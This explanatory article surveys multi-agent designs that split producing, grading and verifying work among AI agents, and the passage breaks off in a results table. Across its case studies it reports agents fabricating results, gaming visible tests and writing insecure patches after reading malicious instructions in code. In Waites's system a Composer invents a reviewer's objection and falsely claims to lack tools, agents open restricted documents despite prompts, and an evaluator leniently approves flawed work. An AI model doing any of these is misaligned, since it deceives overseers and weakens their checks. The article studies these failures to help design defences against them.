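# Architectures that limit what a single AI agent can do in multi-agent workflows

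## Why one agent should not produce, grade and certify the same work

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model receives a goal, calls tools, reads the results and continues until it decides it has finished. A tool is any program the agent can call, such as a search engine, a calculator, a database query or a program that tests code. In a multi-agent workflow, several agents share one task, and an ordinary program called the orchestrator starts them, passes material between them and selects which runs next.

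Beyond what it learned in training, a model can use only its context, which is the text it receives at each call, such as instructions, earlier conversation and tool results. Whoever fills the context therefore controls what the model can take into account. A session has a fresh context if it starts without another session's conversation, reasoning or drafts.

Work in a multi-agent workflow passes through three roles. The producer makes the work, and the grader scores it against criteria, such as whether the method suits the question. The verifier checks particular claims against evidence, such as whether a number in a report matches the number in a log. Nothing in the technology requires different agents to fill these roles. Afoud and Wu point out that in the common agent design, one model working from one prompt chooses the strategy, takes each step and judges whether the result is adequate,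 and no component outside the loop can reject the output.

### Four ways to a false accuracy figure

Suppose a company asks an agent to train a spam filter, test it on 1,000 emails that the filter has not seen, and report its accuracy. The agent reports 94%, but the filter's true accuracy is 80%.

If a test script crashes, the agent running it may invent a plausible result. Rereading the report will not expose this, because an invented 94% looks the same as a measured one. A log of tool calls will expose it, provided that the agent cannot write to the log. Song (2026) encountered a related problem in an experiment on AI reviewers, reported in *Cross-Context Review*. The session that launched the reviewers also transcribed their findings into the result files, and it kept no raw output. Song later found that 92% of the finding descriptions from one run appeared word for word in the script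 that had written those files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, and excluded the run.

The agent may also have reported the wrong run. For example, it may have trained six filters and given the figure for the luckiest, or given the accuracy on the training emails. Every log entry is genuine in these cases, so the log alone can't show whether the agent reported the right figure. Someone other than the producer has to decide beforehand which run counts, and the verifier has to see all the runs, including those the producer left out. The first version of Song's paper stated that one ranking of four review methods held in all three runs, but on re-examination the favoured method came first in only one.

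A tool can also report its own result misleadingly. Suppose the test script skips 150 emails that it cannot parse, gets 799 of the other 850 right, and prints "accuracy on 1,000 emails: 94%". The agent copies that line accurately, and the log preserves it. Only a verifier that can reach the data independently, count the emails and recompute the score will notice the error. Real pipelines produce subtler cases. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured one model's accuracy on 1,319 arithmetic problems before and after it revised its answers, and found 533 correct answers each time. The records showed that the pipeline had kept the original answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default, although the matching totals could suggest that the model's revisions had fixed as many answers as they broke.

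Last, the grader may accept a weak claim. For example, it may notice that the agent tested the filter on only 50 emails and pass the report anyway. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system with separate coding and evaluating agents saw early evaluators find legitimate faults, convince themselves that the faults were minor, and approve the work. A separate grader is the first remedy, but it wasn't enough here because the evaluators were already separate. A designer can also take the verdict away from the grader by having a program fail any report with an open objection.

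### Fabrication, honest error and exploited tests

Fabrication means presenting something as found, run or observed when it wasn't, whether by accident or on purpose. An agent that loses track of a crashed run and writes down the number it expected has fabricated a result.

In an honest error, the run took place and the agent reported it correctly, but it had, for example, swapped the labels for spam and ordinary mail. An agent exploits a test when it passes the check without achieving what the check is meant to measure, for instance by training the spam filter on the emails that will be used to test it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, distinguish these two failures in software. A coding agent under pressure to pass visible tests may satisfy them but miss their purpose. Without that pressure, it may misread the specification and write both code and tests from the same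 misreading, so that they agree but are both wrong. Sion and April also describe a less visible failure, in which an agent builds the right thing but tests only what it thought of.

It is often hard to tell from the output alone which of these happened, but an architecture can catch the problem without establishing that or the agent's motive. Suppose the orchestrator accepts the accuracy figure only if the log contains the run and a verifier gets roughly the same number using labelled emails that the producer never had. The invented figure fails because the log has no entry for the run. The swapped labels show up when the verifier scores the filter against its own labels, and the filter that memorised its test emails does worse on new ones.

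The same idea appears in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still teach. One of them, separation of privilege, favours a lock that needs two keys over a lock that needs one. If two parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). The lock works the same way against accident and deception, but the cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to fix the model, the instructions or the test.

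### How well models judge their own work

Letting one agent hold all three roles is risky when models are poor critics of their own output. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on reasoning tasks, models that reconsidered an answer without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that newer models may change the size of that effect, so recent measurements carry more weight.

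Zhang tested 29 models whose weights are public. A second, unaided pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Elsewhere it helped, sometimes a great deal. A little algebra explains much of the spread. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

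change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its own answers to an arithmetic test without outside help, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points from 17%. Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on a reading comprehension test and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89% and had far more right answers to spoil. If a model corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones, it breaks even at a starting accuracy of *r*/(*r* + *h*), or about 87% at the larger model's rates. At fixed values of *r* and *h*, a model benefits less from unaided review when its initial answers are more accurate.

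Models miss some errors because of where the text appears, not because they lack the knowledge to correct them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer so far. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the success rate falls when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Appending the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had an ability to correct errors that they weren't using. But when Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected themselves, and presented them as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so moving the text probably recovers only a minority of real mistakes.

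Where a patch appears in the conversation also affects how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of their own code patches. When the patch appeared in the user's message in a fresh context, a working patch outscored a broken one with probability 0.99. The probability fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so one turn later. In another test, models had written insecure patches after reading malicious instructions in the code, and the self-review format made them five times as likely to approve those patches. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. The bias is easy to miss because developers often test monitors on ready-made code from another model, which monitors still rate with a score of 0.99 in the same format.

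A related worry is self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour its own text over other models'. Panickssery and colleagues reported the best-known early result in 2024. As *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises it, models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own writing to some degree, and the better a model recognised it, the more it favoured it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for the bias in a task with checkable answers. They asked judges whether a piece of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. For each judge, they compared how often it wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a few judges were at or below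 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, at 97%, but its few mistakes were heavily concentrated in its own work. On a second benchmark, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Two other studies complicate the case. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a model which failed a question is a poor judge of any answer to it. They reran four earlier experiments, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. About 90% of the apparent self-preference remained. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story elements from a shared list and then grade one another's choices, so that writing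 style could not reveal the author. When the models graded blind, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But the label "your own selection" alone raised scores by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale compared with the label "another language model", regardless of who had made the choice. This is closer than it sounds to Khullar and colleagues' finding that explicit labels hardly mattered, because the label effects they measured were typically within half a point out of ten.

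Most of this dispute does not change the main conclusion for someone designing a workflow. Whether a judge is biased towards its own text or cannot assess answers to questions it got wrong, its grades are least reliable where its work is worst. The remedies differ, because hiding who wrote the text addresses the bias but does not help a judge that cannot assess the answer. A fresh copy of the same model may have the same problem, as may a different model that shares its errors.

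This may be why a fresh context alone helps only modestly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviewers in a fresh session found only 27% of the errors. Their F1 score, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of planted errors found, was 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh review. The fresh reviewers also wrote in English and the others in Korean, so language may explain some of the differences.

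*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a critique from a second model call adds new evidence only if that call had access to an independent observation. The evaluator in Anthropic's system did, because it could click through the running application as a user would. Anthropic's engineer called separating the maker from the judge "a strong lever". The separation did not eliminate leniency, but making a separate evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making a builder critical of its own work. In one comparison, the full system cost over twenty times as much as a single agent. With a later model, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder already handled reliably.

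### Separation of duties and least privilege

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can both complete and approve it. Someone who keeps the books may not judge them fairly, so auditors verify financial statements that others prepared. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) takes the auditor as a model for AI systems. The US standards institute NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to the text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the control addresses the abuse of legitimately held privileges and reduces the risk that someone acting alone, "without collusion", does harm. One of its examples, that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit, applies directly to agents. In the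 spam-filter case, an agent whose runs are logged should not be able to change who writes to the log.

The analogy is weak on collusion. AC-5 relies on two people being less likely to go wrong together than one person alone, but two agents may be copies of one model and so may make the same mistakes. Khullar and colleagues note that a monitor that is lenient toward its own actions has much the same effect as a colluding one, even without any plan to collude.

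Separation of duties governs who may approve the accuracy figure, and least privilege complements it by limiting what each agent can access while doing its part of the work. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The current NIST version, control AC-6 in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, expressly includes processes that act on a user's behalf, which is a fair description of an agent. Under this rule, the producer gets the training emails but not the test labels, and the grader gets the report but not a tool that edits it.

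### Enforced and instructed restrictions

A designer can impose any of these limits by instructing the agent not to do something (an instructed restriction) or by removing its means of doing it (an enforced restriction). For example, the designer can prompt the grader to "ignore the producer's reasoning when you grade", or build an orchestrator that never passes that reasoning to the grader.

Waites considers this the main advantage that artificial organisations have over human ones. A journal can ask its reviewers not to look up an anonymous author, but it has to trust them. An agent without programmatic access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. In Afoud and Wu's design, each judge reads only the piece of work and the specification it must meet, and never sees a transcript. Verdicts also need to be enforced, because a grader's objection is only advice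 if the producer can overrule it. Afoud and Wu use a controller, an ordinary program, to enforce every rejection and stop the run when no retries remain. In their small pilot, with ten questions and a weak model, the versions without verification answered none. The best version with verification answered eight and declined the other two, although some of that gain may come from simple limits on the loop rather than from the checks.

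Enforcing a restriction closes only the channel it covers. A producer that cannot reach the grader's prompt can still write a persuasive report. The restriction also depends on the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a passed check to be reliable. For the spam filter's log, that includes the program that runs the tools and writes the entries, the storage that prevents the agent from changing them, and the path by which the verifier reads them. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on the machine that holds the log, with permission to change the file, then nothing enforces the instruction not to edit the log.

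## A writing system whose writer, fact-checker and critic see different documents

Waites, of the University of Southampton, first tried to restrict agents through prompts alone. An early prototype wrote cover letters and CVs for job applications, and its prompts told each agent which kinds of document to use. But the agents could still open the other documents, and could see this in their tool descriptions. They often ignored the prompts, however strongly worded, so Waites moved the restriction into the software that supplies the documents. This account is Waites's own recollection and includes no counts, and Waites's later paper leaves a formal comparison of the two approaches to future work.

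The prototype grew into the Perseverance Composition Engine, which writes short documents, or sections of longer ones, from sources that a user supplies. Three of its seven agents matter most here. The Composer (the producer) drafts the text, the Corroborator (the verifier) compares its factual claims with the sources, and the Critic (the grader) scores the draft without access to the sources. The other four agents take the user's request, route the work, maintain the catalogue of documents, and condense the message history when it approaches the model's limit.

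The Critic doesn't see the sources because, Waites reasons, an evaluator who knows that evidence exists may judge a claim well supported even when the draft never shows why. Suppose a source describes a trial with 40 patients, and the draft says only that the treatment works. The Corroborator can trace the claim to the trial and pass it. The Critic sees an unsupported claim, as the reader will, and can mark it down. On this view one evaluator can't do both jobs, because anyone who has seen the sources to check the claims can no longer read the draft as a newcomer. Waites bases the argument on an analogy with blind peer review and did not measure whether models have this bias.

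*CoWriter* (2026), a system for people who write together with a model, withholds different information from its reviewing agent. The agent reads the current document and the statement of its goal, but it cannot see the chat history or the activity log. It can also retrieve source material to verify claims, which gives it evidence independent of the draft. Waites's Critic has no such evidence, so everything it contributes has to come from reading the draft closely.

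### How the system withholds a document

Every document in the catalogue carries one of six visibility levels.

| Level | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| PUBLIC | Shared background | All agents |
| CANDIDATE | Source material | Composer, Corroborator and Curator (the catalogue agent), but not the Critic |
| DRAFT | The Composer's drafts | Agents working on the project |
| FEEDBACK | Reports by the Corroborator and the Critic | Agents working on the project |
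| CRITIC | Material for the reviewer | The Critic only |
| ARCHIVE | Old records | Normally no agent in a current project |

An agent finds documents by calling listing functions, which differ by level. The orchestrator gives each new agent only the functions that suit its role. According to Waites, the Critic receives the functions that list public documents, drafts and feedback, but not `candidate_document_list`, which lists the sources. An earlier draft of the paper describes a second barrier, in which the database filters requests by visibility and would refuse to return a hidden document even if an agent managed to request it.

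This keeps the Critic from reading the source documents, but it could still learn some of their contents from the Corroborator's reports. The Corroborator explains in these reports which claims lack support, and may quote the sources. The reports are feedback documents, which the Critic can apparently list. Waites's descriptions are inconsistent on this point. In the earlier draft, Waites writes that the Critic doesn't know what corrections the fact-checker demanded, and an appendix to the later paper limits the Critic to PUBLIC and CRITIC documents.

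The same gap appears in a cleaner version of the design. In *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, Waites (2026) rebuilt the loop in a small programming language that checks, before anything runs, that each agent's output has the form the next agent expects. The critic's input has the type "verdict", so nobody can wire the sources into it by mistake. However, a verdict contains a pass or fail, the draft, and the checker's free-text commentary. The type system guarantees the verdict's form but doesn't restrict what the checker writes in the commentary. The example also takes the finished document from the critic's output, so the critic could rewrite the work it is grading unless the agent settings, which the example omits, copy the text through unchanged.

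According to the package page for *The Perseverance Composition Engine*, a configuration file in the released software defines the visibility levels and lists which agents may read and write at each one. Anyone who can edit that file can give the Critic access to the sources, so the file belongs to the trusted base. The labelling of documents belongs there too, because a source labelled PUBLIC is open to every agent.

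### The loop and its threshold

The Composer cannot declare its own draft finished. The Corroborator reads each draft first and judges it either SUBSTANTIATED or FABRICATED. Its prompt includes the rule that "mostly verified" is not good enough. A FABRICATED draft goes back to the Composer with an explanation of what evidence is missing. A SUBSTANTIATED draft goes on to the Critic, which gives it a score from 0 to 100, meant to estimate the chance that a reputable peer-reviewed journal would accept it. A draft that scores below a threshold, normally 85, returns to the Composer, which keeps the accumulated feedback from both reviewers.

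Waites ran 474 projects through the system in January and February 2026. Of these, 327 (69%) finished successfully, 86 failed, 60 stopped early for reasons such as cancellation by a user, and one was still running when they were counted. A completed project cost $0.29 on average. Dividing the whole bill of $149.22 by the 327 completed projects gives $0.46 each. Waites estimates that a more realistic total, including planning and development, is about $500.

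The Corroborator judged 733 documents and labelled 381 of them (52%) FABRICATED. The label means a document contains at least one unsupported claim, so a long draft with one bad sentence counts the same as an entirely invented one. Successive drafts of one text also count separately. The verdicts came from 167 projects, 94 of which received both kinds. Of the 327 projects that finished, at least 160 had no recorded fact-check. Some of these were probably curation tasks, in which an agent organises documents and drafts nothing, but the headline figure of 474 projects still overstates how often the full loop ran.

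In 98 projects with complete review cycles, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last scored drafts (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 29.6). The abstract's 79% improvement is the average of each project's relative gain, which gives great weight to poor first drafts because a rise from 20 to 85 counts as 325%. Waites reports an average of 4.3 iterations per project, but attributes it to these 98 projects in one place and to 154 projects in another.

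### What the verdicts and scores can show

Waites takes the near-even split between verdicts as a sign that the Corroborator was discriminating between good and bad drafts, and neither waving everything through nor rejecting everything. But the split alone can't show this. Let *p* be the share of documents that really contain an unsupported claim, *s* the share of those that the Corroborator rejects, and *f* the share of sound documents that it wrongly rejects. Then

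share labelled FABRICATED = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A perfect Corroborator rejects 52% of the documents if 52% are bad. A flawed one also rejects 52% if 90% are bad and it catches 55% of those while rejecting a quarter of the sound ones, or if 10% are bad and it rejects 70% of those and half of the sound ones. Labelling documents FABRICATED at random 52% of the time gives the same result whatever they contain. Only a set of documents that someone else has labelled could distinguish these cases.

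The verdicts that Waites describes are mixed. When the system was documenting its own memory features, the Corroborator rejected drafts in six consecutive projects. Some of its objections look sound. One draft presented as routine something a user had requested only once, and another described a graph of document histories that the code did not contain. But Waites also says that some of the rejected capabilities existed and only lacked documentation, and that three further projects resolved the matter by clarifying the text without changing the code.

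In the paper, these rejections count as correct because the evidence wasn't in the documents. That rule is defensible for a fact-checker with a fixed set of sources, but it means a true statement can be labelled FABRICATED. The 52% is therefore a rate of inadequate support, not fabrication. In a human-written epilogue to the earlier draft, Waites calls the fact-checker "obstreperous" and says the system's observed behaviour did supply the evidence. The agents disagreed afterwards about what had happened, and Waites accepted the Composer's account over the Critic's objections.

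The Critic's scores are a weak measure of success for a different reason, because the Composer revises to raise them and the project ends when they are high enough. Final scores will therefore cluster at or above 85 however good the documents are, and the mean gain mostly reflects how far below 85 the first drafts scored. If the final scores averaged 88, for example, the first ones averaged about 63.

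Noise alone can produce some of this gain. If a draft never changed and the Critic's scores for it varied around 75 with a standard deviation of 10, each reading would have about a 16% chance of reaching 85, and five readings would have a 58% chance of producing at least one pass. The record would look as if the draft had improved until it met the standard. Real drafts did change, and often seem to have improved, but measuring by how much would require a reader outside the loop to score the first and last versions in random order.

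### A literature review that nobody could write honestly

In one case in Waites's paper, the Composer could not complete its task without making things up. The user asked for a summary of a literature review, with its main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks. But the source was a raw transcript of a partly failed Google Scholar Labs search, which contained only paper titles, author names and snippets.

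In the first iteration, the Composer invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator labelled the draft FABRICATED. In the second, the Composer acknowledged that the source didn't suit the task and asked for clarification. The Corroborator also labelled this FABRICATED, apparently because it contained no finished document to substantiate. The third draft was a structured bibliography of what the transcript contained. The Corroborator passed it, but the Critic gave it a score of 28 because the task had called for more than extraction.

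In the fourth draft, the Composer refused the task, writing "I will not fabricate thematic synthesis." It explained the mismatch and offered four alternatives for whoever had to decide what to do next. The Critic gave this draft 85. In the fifth draft, the Composer presented the refusal as a success for the institution and added strategies for preventing such tasks, and the Critic gave it 92. Waites does not say why a fifth iteration followed a score of 85, and describes the stopping rule sometimes as reaching the threshold and sometimes as exceeding it.

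Waites argues that the structure made honesty the best available option. The Corroborator blocked invented content, a bare acknowledgement gave the Critic nothing to score, and extraction scored badly. The remaining option was an explicit refusal that offered alternatives, which serves the user far better than a fluent summary of a review that does not exist.

The sequence can also be read less favorably. The Composer's second iteration was already honest, but the system rejected it. Between the second and fourth iterations, the Composer mainly learned to present its refusal as a document with options, and it gained the last seven points after describing that refusal as an achievement. The Critic could not open the transcript, so it could not check whether the refusal was justified. An agent that wrongly but eloquently declared a task impossible might have earned the same 85, since only the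 Corroborator could have caught the error.

The paper calls this behaviour "neither explicitly instructed nor individually incentivised", but both claims are doubtful. The prompt shared by all the agents includes instructions to acknowledge uncertainty and not to fabricate, and the Composer's own prompt also forbids fabrication. Waites attributes the behaviour to scores that rewarded refusal. The prompts make the Composer's fabrication in the first iteration more interesting, because it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate.

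The system had also been reading about itself. It composed the paper from its source code and Waites's notes, over roughly 500 projects that Waites directed and corrected. Waites deposited an earlier draft in February. According to the university's record of that draft, the system received it as a reference for another task, failed the task for lack of suitable sources, and spontaneously asked to add a case study on "honest refusal". The draft already contained a section praising honest refusal, so the Composer may have been imitating what it had read.

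Waites replies that a similar case came earlier, before the system had encountered the idea. According to Waites's draft, a user asked the Composer to correct a statement about whether the Concierge, the agent that talks to users, remembers a conversation within a session. The Composer did so in its first revision, and the fact-checker passed it after consulting the code. In the next three iterations, the Composer invented an objection from the fact-checker, claimed to lack tools that it had already used, and reinterpreted the instruction to avoid carrying it out. The fact-checker rejected all three, and consulted its own history to show that it had never made the objection. In the fifth iteration, the Composer reported that the code contradicted the requested correction and asked which was right, and the fact-checker labelled this SUBSTANTIATED.

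This suggests that refusal can emerge without an example text to copy, although the passage under revision belonged to a section on organisational theory. The fact-checker's verdicts were inconsistent. It passed both the first and fifth revisions, even though they made incompatible claims about the same code. It also accepted a request for clarification here but rejected one in the literature-review task.

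### Waites's replies and the experiments still to run

Waites concedes that the case studies are illustrations rather than proof, that every result comes from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in one domain, and that people supervised the work throughout. Waites also concedes that the study could not separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of following instructions. Waites argues that several kinds of evidence together still show correction at scale, and offers the six rejected projects as evidence from a setting where the system was not studying itself. But in those projects the system was documenting its own memory features, so they don't provide that evidence.

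In an appendix to the published text, the human author vouches for the list of software components and adds a small override: "The Corroborator need not object to these factual claims about implementation frameworks." This records the exception honestly, but it also shows that someone who controls the documents could direct the fact-checker as well as the writer.

Waites proposes three sets of experiments to address the main gaps. The first would compare the system with a single agent that fills every role, and with a version in which agents receive instructions about information boundaries but no software enforces them. Waites predicts that the enforced version will detect more fabrication and improve quality more than either, and accepts that the theory would be weakened if it does not. The second would repeat the tasks with other companies' models and with open ones such as Llama and Mistral.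 The third would test the system on tasks other than writing documents. Waites estimates that the experiments would take two person-years of work, plus computing costs.

It would be useful to add a version with the same separate agents in which the Critic can freely read the sources. The single agent differs from the full system in roles, context and access, so a gap in their results would not show that hiding the sources from the Critic helped. A later section covers how to design such comparisons.

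### The Team of Rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, January 2026) describes an Isotopes AI product that analyses financial data with more than fifty specialised agents. Planners decide what to do, executors do it, and critics can veto the result.

A planner turns the user's request into a graph of steps and writes the criteria that the results must meet. Nothing runs until the user approves this plan. A separate team then writes code for each step, and the code runs in a remote environment that holds the data. The planner sees summaries, descriptions of the data's structure and perhaps some sample rows, but not the full data or the team's failed attempts. When a critic rejects a result, the team tries again under the same plan, and if it keeps failing, the problem goes back to the user. An ordinary program decides which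 step comes next. Writers and critics run on models from different providers so that they are less likely to make the same errors.

Waites hides the sources so that the Critic will judge the text on its own. This system limits what planners see, mainly to keep them from being overwhelmed by data and to stop the details of execution from distorting the plan. Its critics see the results of running the code, whereas Waites's Critic has only prose to judge. In one task the system had to extract data from nine invoices. The code for the healthcare invoices ran without an error but left out the invoice numbers, and it took four iterations to satisfy the critic. Without that check, the table would have looked complete, but the missing numbers would have broken the audit trail.

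The abstract reports "over 90% internal error interception prior to user exposure". The figure comes from 522 sessions with customers.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 130 |
| Recovered after the code critic objected | 337 |
| Recovered after the chart critic objected | 7 |
| Recovered after the final output critic objected | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |
| **Total** | **522** |

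The first four rows add up to 481 sessions, or 92.1% of the total. This success rate includes 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to intercept. Of the 392 sessions that needed intervention, the critics resolved 351, or 89.5%.

The definition of an error matters more than this small correction. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count a session as containing an error if a critic demanded another attempt or the user rejected the result, which gives a "base error rate" of 75%. If a critic rejects sound code and then approves the next version, the session counts as an interception. They acknowledge that they could not measure such false rejections. The users' verdict is a better measure than the Critic's score in Waites's system because the users are outside the loop, but a wrong total that neither they nor the critics notice still counts as a success.

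The paper also multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that escaped each layer of critics, obtains 7.8%, and notes that this matches the observed rejection rate of 7.9%. The two figures have to match because the calculation, 392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48, reduces to 41/522, which is the observed rejection rate. The match is therefore not evidence for the assumption that the layers fail independently.

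Retries consumed 38.6% of the credits customers spent in the 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The most difficult sessions, with six or more extra iterations, made up 28% of the group and used 68% of the retry credits.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, unlike Waites, ran a single-agent baseline, on one reconciliation task that contained a $40 discrepancy. The single agent correctly identified the discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials and was highly confident in every trial. When the researchers asked it to verify correct answers, it changed 3 of 5 to wrong ones. This test measures how often self-review makes a right answer wrong but not how often it corrects a wrong one, so it cannot show the net effect. The full system was right in 18 of 20 trials. It also took two to four times as long and used several models, and the researchers don't say whether the single agent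 could run code, so the separate critics may not account for all of the improvement. With so few trials, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.14 for the difference, which is weak evidence that the full system is more accurate even on this one task.

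## A coding agent checked by a separate verifying agent

A verifier that checks software has an advantage over Waites's Critic because it can run the program. The usual check is a test suite, in which each test pairs an input or a sequence of actions with the result a correct program should produce. But coding agents now often write both the program and its tests, then report that everything passes. Sion and April propose having a second agent do the checking, and they measured how many more faults its tests detect.

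### Three weaknesses of self-testing

Suppose an agent builds a payment service that must never charge a customer twice for one payment. The customer's app attaches a label, called an idempotency key, to each payment and sends the same key when it retries. The specification ties each key to the customer, so the service should still recognize a retry after the customer logs out and back in.

The three failures that Sion and April distinguish could all occur here. An agent that works until the tests pass may write a special rule for the one payment that appears in them, because the tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs and nothing in the loop favours a program that handles the rest. It may misread the specification and tie keys to the login session in both the code and the tests. Or it may build the service correctly but never test a retry after a new login, so a later change could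 break it without failing any test.

To measure how much visible tests flatter a program, they use a second suite that comes from the same specification but that the builder never sees. For the program *P* that an agent produces on a task drawn from some set,

evaluation gap = Pr[*P* passes the visible tests] − Pr[*P* passes the hidden tests].

If an agent's programs pass the visible tests on all 20 tasks and the hidden tests on 15, the gap is 25 percentage points. Incomplete tests do not affect the gap when a program is correct, because a correct program passes both suites.

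A gap can also arise when the agent did nothing wrong. In a pilot on 20 small programming tasks, Sion and April's builder failed the hidden tests once, because those tests assumed a treatment of negative numbers that the task had not specified. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found the same problem on a larger scale. In one benchmark, 25 of 98 graded milestones contained a test that depended on a name or file path that the task never stated and the agent could not infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

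### Five principles and three kinds of independence

The framework has a builder, a verifier and a human who approves what the verifier must demonstrate and decides on release. Five principles govern their relations:

1. Nothing the builder makes, including its own tests, counts as release evidence by itself.
2. The builder never sees the verifier's tests, only reproducible examples of failure. Otherwise those tests would become its next target.
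3. The verifier writes its first tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the code.
4. The verifier demonstrates defects but does not repair them, because a verifier that repairs becomes a second builder.
5. The final report lists what nobody verified, and a human makes the decision.

The fourth principle rules out the arrangement in Waites's typed-language example, where the critic could rewrite the document it was grading.

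Independent verification has long been used for critical software. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence between the organisation that builds a system and the one that checks it. Sion and April adapt all three to agents. A verifier is technically independent if it does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files; it may also run on a different model. It is managerially independent if the builder's loop does not start, configure or stop it. Sion and April replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means that the verifier's objective does not depend on the builder's success.

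A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. Many coding agents can launch a reviewing agent. The reviewer may have a fresh context, but if the builder writes its instructions, the builder can ask it to look only at formatting, or launch another reviewer when the first one objects. That reviewer has some technical independence but no managerial independence. Sion and April's experiment varied only technical independence, so their results don't show how much the other two kinds matter.

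### From contract to counterexample

A specification describes what the software must do, while a verification contract describes what someone must demonstrate before a human accepts it. In Sion and April's example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract breaks this into claims that a test could refute, such as that no request by one user returns another user's document through a direct link, list, search or export. It then names the evidence required for each claim, such as tests over long sequences of requests, or a formal proof if the claim is critical.

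The contract also records open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. An agent may draft it, but a human approves it before any code exists, so the builder cannot shape the claims to suit its program. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not lines of code, which matters when agents write more code than anyone can review.

Verification then has two phases. In the first, the verifier has the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, meaning the commands it accepts, but not the code behind them. It writes its tests and freezes them. In the second phase, it can read the code and add tests, but it cannot change the frozen ones. It also uses mutation analysis, which makes copies of the program with one small change each, such as "greater than" in place of "at least". If every test still passes on an altered copy, the verifier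 writes a new test to catch that change.

When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the behaviour the verifier observed and the claim it violated, but not the test or a suggested fix. After the builder revises the program, the verifier reruns all the frozen tests.

This limits what the builder can learn about the tests, but each counterexample still reveals one input. The builder could write a special rule for that input and pass the same test next time. Tests that draw new inputs on every run are harder to defeat this way, which is a reason to prefer them for any claim that has already failed once.

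The contract and the final report are proposals that the experiment did not include. Its verifiers worked directly from the specification, and no human made release decisions.

### The experiment with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested the two phases on three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the first, which handles documents and payments, and planted 14 faults in it. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was a single local edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The model-written services matter because Sion and April had revised their own specification after a pilot, and so knew which interactions agents tended to leave untested.

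The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, first wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds of revision. All five conditions started from that program. In one, the builder's tests were the only evidence. In three others, a fresh session of the same model wrote tests before seeing the code, after seeing it, or both. In the last, GPT-5.5 wrote tests both before and after seeing the code. Sion and April ran every service five times. They counted a fault as detected if the faulty program failed at least one valid test, meaning one that the reference program passes.

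| Source of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average | False expectations | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | – |
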